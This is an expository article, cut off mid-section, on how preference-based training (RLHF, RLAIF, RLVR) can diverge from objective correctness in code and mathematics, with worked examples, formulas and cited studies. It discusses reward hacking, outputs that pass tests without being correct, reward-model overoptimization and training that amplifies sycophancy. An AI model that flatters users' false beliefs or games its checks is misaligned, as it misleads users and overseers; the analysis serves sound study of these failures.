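# Limits of preference-based reinforcement learning where quality can be checked

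## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and when is quality objective?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on judgments of which of two or more outputs is better. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful tone or a good summary, so developers estimate the reward from comparisons. If people make the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If an AI model makes them, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers also use these methods for programming and mathematics, where there is often an objective criterion, meaning a standard that anyone can apply without asking which output someone likes. In those fields, the preferred answer may not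 be the one that best meets the criterion.

Take a request for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. One answer is bare code:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    s = sorted(set(xs))
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

The other answer opens with a paragraph on why one pass through the list beats sorting, documents the function's argument and return value, and adds a usage example. The body of its function is this:

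```python
first = second = None
for x in xs:
    if first is None or x > first:
        first, second = x, first
    elif second is None or x > second:
        second = x
return second
```

On `[3, 1, 2]` both functions return 2. On `[5, 5, 3]` the bare function correctly returns 3, but the documented one returns 5 because its loop can count a repeat of the largest value as the second largest.

Suppose a rater with a few minutes to spare prefers the documented answer. The training data gain one entry containing the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The entry doesn't record why the rater chose that answer, whether the rater ran the code, or whether either function works. Lambert, in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Some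 labeling interfaces also record the strength of the preference, on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers tend to reduce the rating to a binary choice before training on it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early application of the method to language models that already had the main parts. People picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and a penalty kept the trained model close to the original. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a much wider range of tasks, producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

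OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the labelers ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine outputs, and used them to train the reward model. The reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

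To get from pairs to scores, the method needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of the loss

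$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the documented function one point above the bare one, it predicts that a rater will prefer the documented function with probability 0.73, and the loss on the pair is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the documented function's score. The loss is calculated without checking whether either function works.

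The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a hundred points to both changes nothing. Pairwise data can therefore identify only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The scale has no natural zero that separates correct from incorrect. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Given two broken functions, the reward model still learns to rank one above the other.

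In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the thing that training adjusts: a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\tau$ setting its strength. The reward model is an imperfect estimate, so without the penalty the policy can end up producing outputs that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues optimized this kind of objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

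The exact solution has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues give:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

Raising an output's score by $\tau$ multiplies its odds against another output by $e$, about 2.7, so training can amplify a slight but consistent taste among raters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived from the same formula and skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the score difference between two outputs in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to them. Substituting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the policy directly on the pairs. DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes that one number per output explains the preferences.

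InstructGPT was trained using labelers' preferences and also evaluated on them. Labelers preferred its largest version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

### AI labels and verifiable rewards

Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, replaced them with labels from an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs or chooses between them. The judge's prompt contains instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" become a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. The order of the responses affects the judge's choice, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels and left the rest of the pipeline essentially unchanged. They also tried a simpler method without a reward model, in which the judge rates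 each output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling. For correctness, though, how Lee and colleagues measured quality matters more than these results. They assessed the judge by how often it agreed with human labelers, and the trained models mostly by human preference. The tasks were summarization and dialogue, where no program could have determined which response was better. An AI judge working this way would read the two Python functions without running them, as the human rater did.

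A verifiable reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks the output, instead of from a judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier. Outputs that pass the check receive a fixed reward, and all others receive zero. *Tulu 3* applied this to mathematics problems with known answers and to instructions with checkable constraints. For code, the verifier would usually be a set of tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that RLVR has no reward model error and names one remaining failure, outputs that pass the check without being correct. For example, both Python functions would pass a test suite that happened to contain no input with a repeated maximum.

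Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and reinforces outputs that beat the estimate. GRPO drops this network and instead samples a group of outputs, or rollouts, for the same prompt. It then compares each rollout's reward with the group's average to compute an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$. Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the second-largest function and two pass the tests. With the binary rewards described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the two passing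 rollouts more probable and those of the other six less probable, again with a cap on each update and a KL penalty. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

GRPO can use rewards from any source. *DeepSeekMath* ran it with a learned reward model, sampling 64 outputs per question, and in the paper's comparison of methods, the labels for that reward model came from checking answers. Lambert describes preference pairs for mathematics in which the chosen response is a correct answer and the rejected response is an incorrect one. A learned reward can therefore target correctness, and a "preference" dataset may not record anyone's preferences, so what matters is how each label was decided.

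### The standard, the rater and the reward model

Training a model on preferences about code involves three quantities. The first is the true standard, which here is whether the function returns the right value for every valid list. The second is the judgment a rater reaches in limited time. The third is the reward model's prediction of that judgment, and it is the only one that the policy's training uses directly.

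Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their training labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by labelers left out of training. The closeness of the first two figures doesn't show that the reward models have reached the limit set by human disagreement. If labelers judge independently, 72.6% agreement is compatible with a best possible predictor that matches a single labeler anywhere from about 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure holds if labelers choose at random on slightly more than half of the comparisons and always agree on the rest, and the higher one if they are equally likely to disagree on every comparison.

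These percentages don't measure how often the labelers were right. More comparisons from the same raters would help the reward model match their judgments more closely, but wouldn't bring those judgments closer to the standard. If the documented function reliably misleads raters, a better reward model will predict their mistake more reliably.

Mathematics gives some evidence of the other gap, because raters' judgments can be checked there. In the PRM800K dataset, people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the dataset's annotations are incorrect, despite careful work by well-trained annotators. Those annotators were explicitly asked to judge correctness. A rater asked to pick the better answer has, if anything, less reason to look for errors, though a figure from one dataset of mathematical steps can't be applied to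 code reviews.

Liu and colleagues describe statistical models that allow for unreliable annotators. Each annotator has a parameter $\beta$ that multiplies the score difference, so a careful annotator's choices follow the scores closely and a careless one's are nearly random. More elaborate versions let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt, since the same person may judge some topics well and others poorly. These models help with noise, but they can't correct a mistake that most annotators share, because the scores come from the annotators' own choices. An annotator who spots a bug that most others miss therefore looks unreliable. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, annotators could also misread what the user wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts.

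### Sorting the qualities of software

How well we can apply the true standard depends on which quality we are judging. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, observe that a program may compile but fail its tests, meet its functional requirements but have a security flaw, or behave correctly but be slow or hard to understand. It helps to sort these qualities by how we could determine whether a program has them.

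| How to establish it | Qualities | The two functions above |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Compilation, passing tests | Both run; only the bare one handles `[5, 5, 3]` |
| Measurement by tools | Running time, complexity, static-analysis warnings | One pass against a sort; complexity of 6 against 2; the bare one draws a warning for its missing documentation |
| Expert judgment against conventions | Readability, maintainability | Reviewers could defend either |

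Running code is the most reliable way to check its correctness, but some code can't be run. Masud and colleagues point out that code completion often involves fragments that aren't runnable, and that reliable execution signals are often missing or weak when the task is to find or repair a vulnerability. Correctness is just as objective in these cases, but harder to check.

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) used tools to measure code quality in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They measured efficiency by counting processor instructions, which vary less than running times because other activity on the machine doesn't affect them. They measured complexity by cyclomatic complexity, the number of linearly independent paths through a program, and conciseness by length in tokens. They also used the static analyzer Pylint, which inspects code without running it, to flag "code smells", patterns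 that may point to deeper problems. All of these measurements are repeatable, but lower numbers don't necessarily mean better code, since the shortest program is often not the one a colleague would want to maintain.

Yin and colleagues instead classify preferences by whether we can know that a solution is the best possible. They count correctness, security and freedom from code smells as having an "objectively verifiable" optimum, but not efficiency, complexity and conciseness, because there may always be an undiscovered solution that is faster or simpler. For judging a reward, it matters more whether we can rank two given answers correctly, and an instruction count does that well for speed. Security seems harder to verify than their classification suggests, because a scanner can confirm that a known weakness is present, but a clean scan doesn't prove that the code is safe.

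The last row of the table is only partly objective. Some of it consists of rules that a tool can enforce, such as a team's naming conventions. Pylint's warnings mostly check conventions like these, so there is no sharp line between this row and the middle one. Maintainability is also partly a matter of fact, because it depends on how long later changes take and how many new bugs they introduce, but these can't be measured until months after any training run has ended. Until then, an experienced reviewer's opinion is evidence about them, mixed with habit and taste. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the documented function's long introduction without either being mistaken.

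In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with a reference, and proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle can check a formal proof line by line. But an answer can match the reference even if the reasoning behind it is unsound. A proof written in ordinary prose is objectively valid or invalid, but it takes an expert reader to check it. A program can also measure a proof's length, but mathematicians have to judge its clarity and elegance.

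The closest thing to a test for factual questions is looking up the answer, which works for a date or an officeholder but much less well for whether an account leaves out something important. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer and more careful in tone, so we can't tell from the label which of these qualities led to the choice.

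## Why can a reward learned from preferences conflict with an objective standard?

A rater who prefers the documented `second_largest` to the bare one may have missed the bug in the documented version. Another may have noticed it and decided that good documentation matters more than handling the occasional list with a repeated maximum. Both choices add the same entry to the training data. Comparisons also don't record how much better the chosen answer is, a single score has to represent raters who disagree, and training amplifies small errors in that score. Any of these can make the reward conflict with correctness, and fixing one doesn't fix the rest.

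### Raters can miss a defect or forgive it

Suppose raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 55% of the time. Perhaps 10% of them notice the error and reject the answer, while the other 90% judge by presentation and choose the polished answer 61% of the time. Or perhaps everyone notices the error and 55% think the polish outweighs it. Both cases produce the same labels but need different remedies. Showing raters a failed test would change many choices in the first case but none in the second, because those raters already knew the answer was wrong.

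Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give two explanations for why raters favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. One is that a rater who shares the user's misconception can't see what is wrong with the agreeing answer. If this happens often, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as when a programmer writes "my loop already handles repeats, just document it" and then judges the replies, but this is a conjecture they didn't test. The other is that a rater may recognise the mistake and still favour the more supportive answer. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

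If raters knowingly value something other than the objective standard, a reward model that scores wrong answers above correct ones may have learned their preferences correctly. A verifier that does the same has a faulty specification, which someone can look for and repair.

### Comparisons record order but not size

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, so B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, A is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always select the best model available to it, because very different values can produce identical comparison results.

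Preference training can reduce the loss on some examples while increasing it on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the examples.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference between two answers from how often people choose one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that raters would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost always prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. For code, this could easily favour the wrong things, because a missing comment is visible at a glance and a security flaw often isn't. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the model has to estimate the frequency from similar pairs.

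As an alternative, labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, producing more than 25,000 judgments. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing between the responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. Some advantage is expected because the first model was tested on the quantity it was trained to predict, but the result shows that the amounts are consistent enough to learn. The payments were hypothetical, though, and a labeler who hasn't noticed a bug won't offer anything to have it fixed.

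Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited noiseless comparisons, collected during training, may not make up for the missing sizes. They treat a pretrained model as a set $S$ of problem-solving strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. There are far more possible queries than strategies or internal states, so the model can't choose the ideal strategy for every query.

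They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there is some measure of quality on which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|S|}$. Noise in the choices doesn't necessarily help. Under a version of Bradley-Terry in which an answer twice as good wins twice as often, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to $|S|$. These are worst-case results, so we can't infer from them how large the loss is on a typical task.

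Suppose a model faces ten mathematics problems that it can't tell apart in advance. A direct strategy solves nine of them, and a strategy that checks its work and backtracks solves all ten. On the nine problems that both solve, a rater reasonably prefers the direct strategy's shorter solution. The direct strategy therefore wins nine of the ten comparisons, even though it is less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this kind of preference using 50 reasoning and mathematics questions. For each question, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as a simulated annotator, choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with the labeling instructions from Ouyang and colleagues and with a short request to pick the better response. Human raters might choose differently. But because both answers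 were correct, it is hard to call any single choice by the simulated annotator a mistake, so finding more careful raters can't solve this problem by itself.

One way around this is to have raters declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. The direct strategy's nine wins would then become ties, and the careful strategy's single win would decide the comparison. This works when success is essentially pass or fail. For graded qualities, Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result showing that a few numerical scores, on the order of $\log^2|S|$, are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Ordinal data is therefore least limiting where the standard is binary and raters can apply it.

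### Pooling raters who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward to comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following, or whether they noticed a bug.

One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Including it adds an average of 3.2 units per user, but leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers without it.

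With more than two outputs, the result isn't simply majority rule either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average rate of winning against all the outputs in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

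Here $p(a,b)$ is the proportion of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. To see how this can affect correctness, we can add a third function to the earlier pair, with the same bug as the documented one but less documentation. Suppose 60% of raters find the bug and rank the bare, correct function first, then the fully documented one, then the lightly documented one. The other 40% miss the bug and rank the functions from most to least documented.

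| Function | Wins against bare | Wins against lightly documented | Wins against fully documented | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, correct | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Lightly documented, buggy | 40% | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Fully documented, buggy | 40% | 100% | – | 1.4 |

Suppose raters compare a correct function with no documentation, a buggy function with full documentation, and an inferior copy of the buggy function. They prefer the correct function to each of the others 60% of the time, but the fully documented function has the highest sum of win rates because they always prefer it to its copy. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these percentages therefore scores the fully documented function about 0.31 points above the correct one. If raters had compared only those two functions, the correct one would have scored higher, so adding the inferior copy to the data reverses their ranking.

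A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such an option among the known defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. It also relays Dai and Fleisig's caution about comparing RLHF to voting: elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data.

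Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that pooling does little harm when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output's value. The reward then ranks outputs by their average value, under mild conditions on the noise. Bugs don't add the same kind of noise to every output, because missing one raises the apparent value of only the buggy answer. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

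They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion the raters used. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness data for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. Having the reward model predict a range of scores, and using the low end of the range, reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A developer who mixed security reviews with ratings of general helpfulness would run into the same problem.

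Changing the voting rule helps somewhat. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter $\beta$ for how closely choices follow the user's own utilities. For each training method, it finds the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. For RLHF the ratio is at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when the policy has to stay near the starting model. For Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, the ratio is about $\beta/2$. When each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower ratio.

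Without a limit on how far the policy can move, the Nash method would choose the correct function in the table. But if 60% of raters missed the bug, it would choose the buggy function, because a voting rule uses only the raters' votes.

### How training turns 55% into 88%

So far the errors are in the reward. How much they affect the outputs depends on the optimization, and the formula given earlier for the ideal policy makes this easy to calculate. To derive it, fix a prompt $x$ and define

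$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \ln Z(x)$$

Now substitute this into the training objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

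$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tau \ln Z(x) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

Return to the raters who choose the polished wrong answer 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward that fits them exactly puts the wrong answer ahead by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With only these two answers available, training multiplies the odds of the wrong one by $(0.55/0.45)^{1/\tau}$. The resulting share depends on the penalty $\tau$ and on how often the starting model gave the wrong answer:

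| $\tau$ | Wrong answer's share, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

At $\tau = 1$ and equal starting shares, the policy reproduces the raters' split. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy comes to produce the majority's choice almost every time, even if the majority is narrow, although the raters are no more confident and the reward model has made no error in predicting them. The result is worse for the three functions in the earlier table. From equal starting shares at $\tau = 0.1$, the fully documented buggy function ends up with about 95% of the outputs, even though 60% of raters found its bug.

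A good starting model offers some protection, as the last column shows, but a bad one can limit the effect of a sound preference. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), the two-answer formula multiplies each answer's starting share by its preference share, as happens here at $\tau = 1$. If the starting model gives the correct answer only 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, the correct answer's share rises to just 1.5%. The paper calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse".

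These figures are for the ideal case, in which training reaches the exact optimum and nobody rescales the reward. Real training stops short of that optimum.

### When optimization increases sycophancy

Real models have many possible outputs of each kind, and some wrong answers score well while others score badly. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens then. They take prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the starting model's probabilities of endorsing and correcting, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ over its endorsing and correcting responses. At the optimum, the probability of endorsing the false belief changes by

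$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy increases on a prompt exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. The product $p_1p_0$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that reliably corrects the user changes little unless the reward gap is very large or the penalty very weak. The formula follows from a more general theorem that holds for any bounded property of the outputs. For example, we could instead divide the responses into code with and without a vulnerability.

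When optimization is weak, meaning that $\tau$ is large, the condition becomes simpler: endorsing responses have to score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to the raters with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. For the Bradley-Terry model it is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

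Here $y_1$ is a random endorsing response, $y_0$ a random correcting one, and $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing response. If the raters' choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, $B(x)$ equals the average reward gap. In that case, if $B(x)$ is positive, a small amount of optimization makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt. If the choices fit only approximately, the conclusion still holds when $B(x)$ is large enough relative to the fitting error.

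$B(x)$ averages log-odds, so it can disagree with a count of wins. Suppose 90% of endorsing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so blatant that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing responses then win 54% of all comparisons, but $B(x)$ is about −0.1, because the few responses that almost always lose have very negative log-odds, while the rest have only slightly positive ones.

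Stronger optimization can also reverse whether sycophancy rises or falls. If every endorsing response scores 1, a tenth of the corrections score 3 and the other corrections score 0, then sycophancy rises at $\tau = 2$ but falls at $\tau = 1$. The lower $\tau$ gives more weight to the few corrections that score 3, enough to outweigh the endorsing responses' advantage over the other corrections.

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to represent any scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. To test how reward affects behaviour, Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by whether public reward models scored endorsement or correction higher on average. Endorsement scored higher on a substantial minority of prompts. They then used best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose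 on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and fell on the others. The experiment doesn't show that the raters' biases caused the reward gaps.

They also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \tau \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to the policy ordinary training would have produced. If the 55% example is about a false belief, the penalty is 0.20, which equals the reward gap, so the wrong answer's share returns to 50%. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't make the model more truthful than it was at the start.

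The correction also requires a detector that recognizes when a response endorses the user's belief, and someone has to know that the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal in best-of-$n$ sampling. They warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. In programming, a reliable detector of wrong answers would already be a verifier, so developers could use it to reward correctness directly.

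### Optimizing past the reward model's accuracy

In the 55% example, the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Actual reward models also make errors that a policy can exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the early measurements of this effect that later work builds on. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

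The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

where the coefficients depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that the formula still held. Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. In their setup, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

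The proxy must have been systematically wrong about the outputs that the policy moved towards, because random error wouldn't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected. Raters' mistakes can't be the cause either, since every label agreed with the gold model. In practice, any bias in the labels adds to this problem. The gold model was also trained on human preferences, so the curve peaks where predicted preference is highest, which may not be where correctness is highest.

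Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments of which output is better replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

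More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their theory, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Letting the policy move much further than $\ln M$ therefore brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Data also have steeply diminishing returns. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles $\ln M$ and raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

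The theory drastically simplifies by treating responses as independent draws from a bell curve. But the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain is measured by the gold model's preferences, not by correctness.

### When the learned reward ranks outputs correctly

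A conflict is not inevitable. If raters detect defects reliably and give them enough weight, the learned reward ranks correct answers highest, and optimization makes them more likely. If raters choose the correct answer just 55% of the time, optimization at $\tau = 0.1$ would raise its share from 50% to 88%.

Raters as a group can favor a correct answer over a polished one with a bug, even if many of them miss the bug. Suppose raters who miss it choose the polished answer 80% of the time, and those who notice it choose the correct answer 90% of the time. The correct answer then wins most comparisons if more than 43% of raters notice the bug. Letting raters run the code could be enough to pass that threshold. But if those who notice the bug still choose the polished answer more than half the time, the correct answer loses most comparisons no matter how many raters notice.

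When there are several kinds of error, a correct answer can win most of its comparisons and still not get the highest reward. Consider a correct function and two equally polished buggy ones. One has an obvious bug that 90% of raters notice, and the other has a subtle bug that only 10% notice. Raters who notice a bug always choose the correct function over the buggy one, and those who miss it choose the buggy one 80% of the time. The correct function wins 92% of its comparisons with the obvious bug and 28% with the subtle one, or 60% overall. But the function with the subtle bug has the highest Borda count and therefore the highest reward. If the policy initially writes all three functions equally often, training at $\tau = 0.1$ would make it write the one with the subtle bug almost every time.

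## Do people prefer the code that is better by engineering standards?

A learned reward can favour correct code only if raters notice defects and care about them. Developers can usually tell which of two programs is correct, but they are less reliable at judging speed and overlook most security flaws. Experts' ratings of how heavily code should be commented differ about as much as random numbers would. The evidence comes from studies published between 2023 and 2026, mostly of models since replaced by newer ones. The studies differ in who judged the code, how long they had, whether they could run it, and whether their choices could be compared with an independent standard.

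### Asking developers about one property at a time

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct measurements. In the study, 18 developers compared pairs of Python programs for correctness, efficiency or security. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority's answer counted. They could test the programs by hand, and each spent 7.8 minutes per pair on average.

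The standard for better code depended on the property. Each of the 660 correctness pairs contained a human-written solution and a model's solution that had failed a test. Each of the 352 efficiency pairs contained a faster and a slower program, ranked by the number of processor instructions they used. Each of the 207 security pairs contained a program with a vulnerability that a static analyzer had flagged and a repaired version, written by GPT-4o, that the analyzer no longer flagged.

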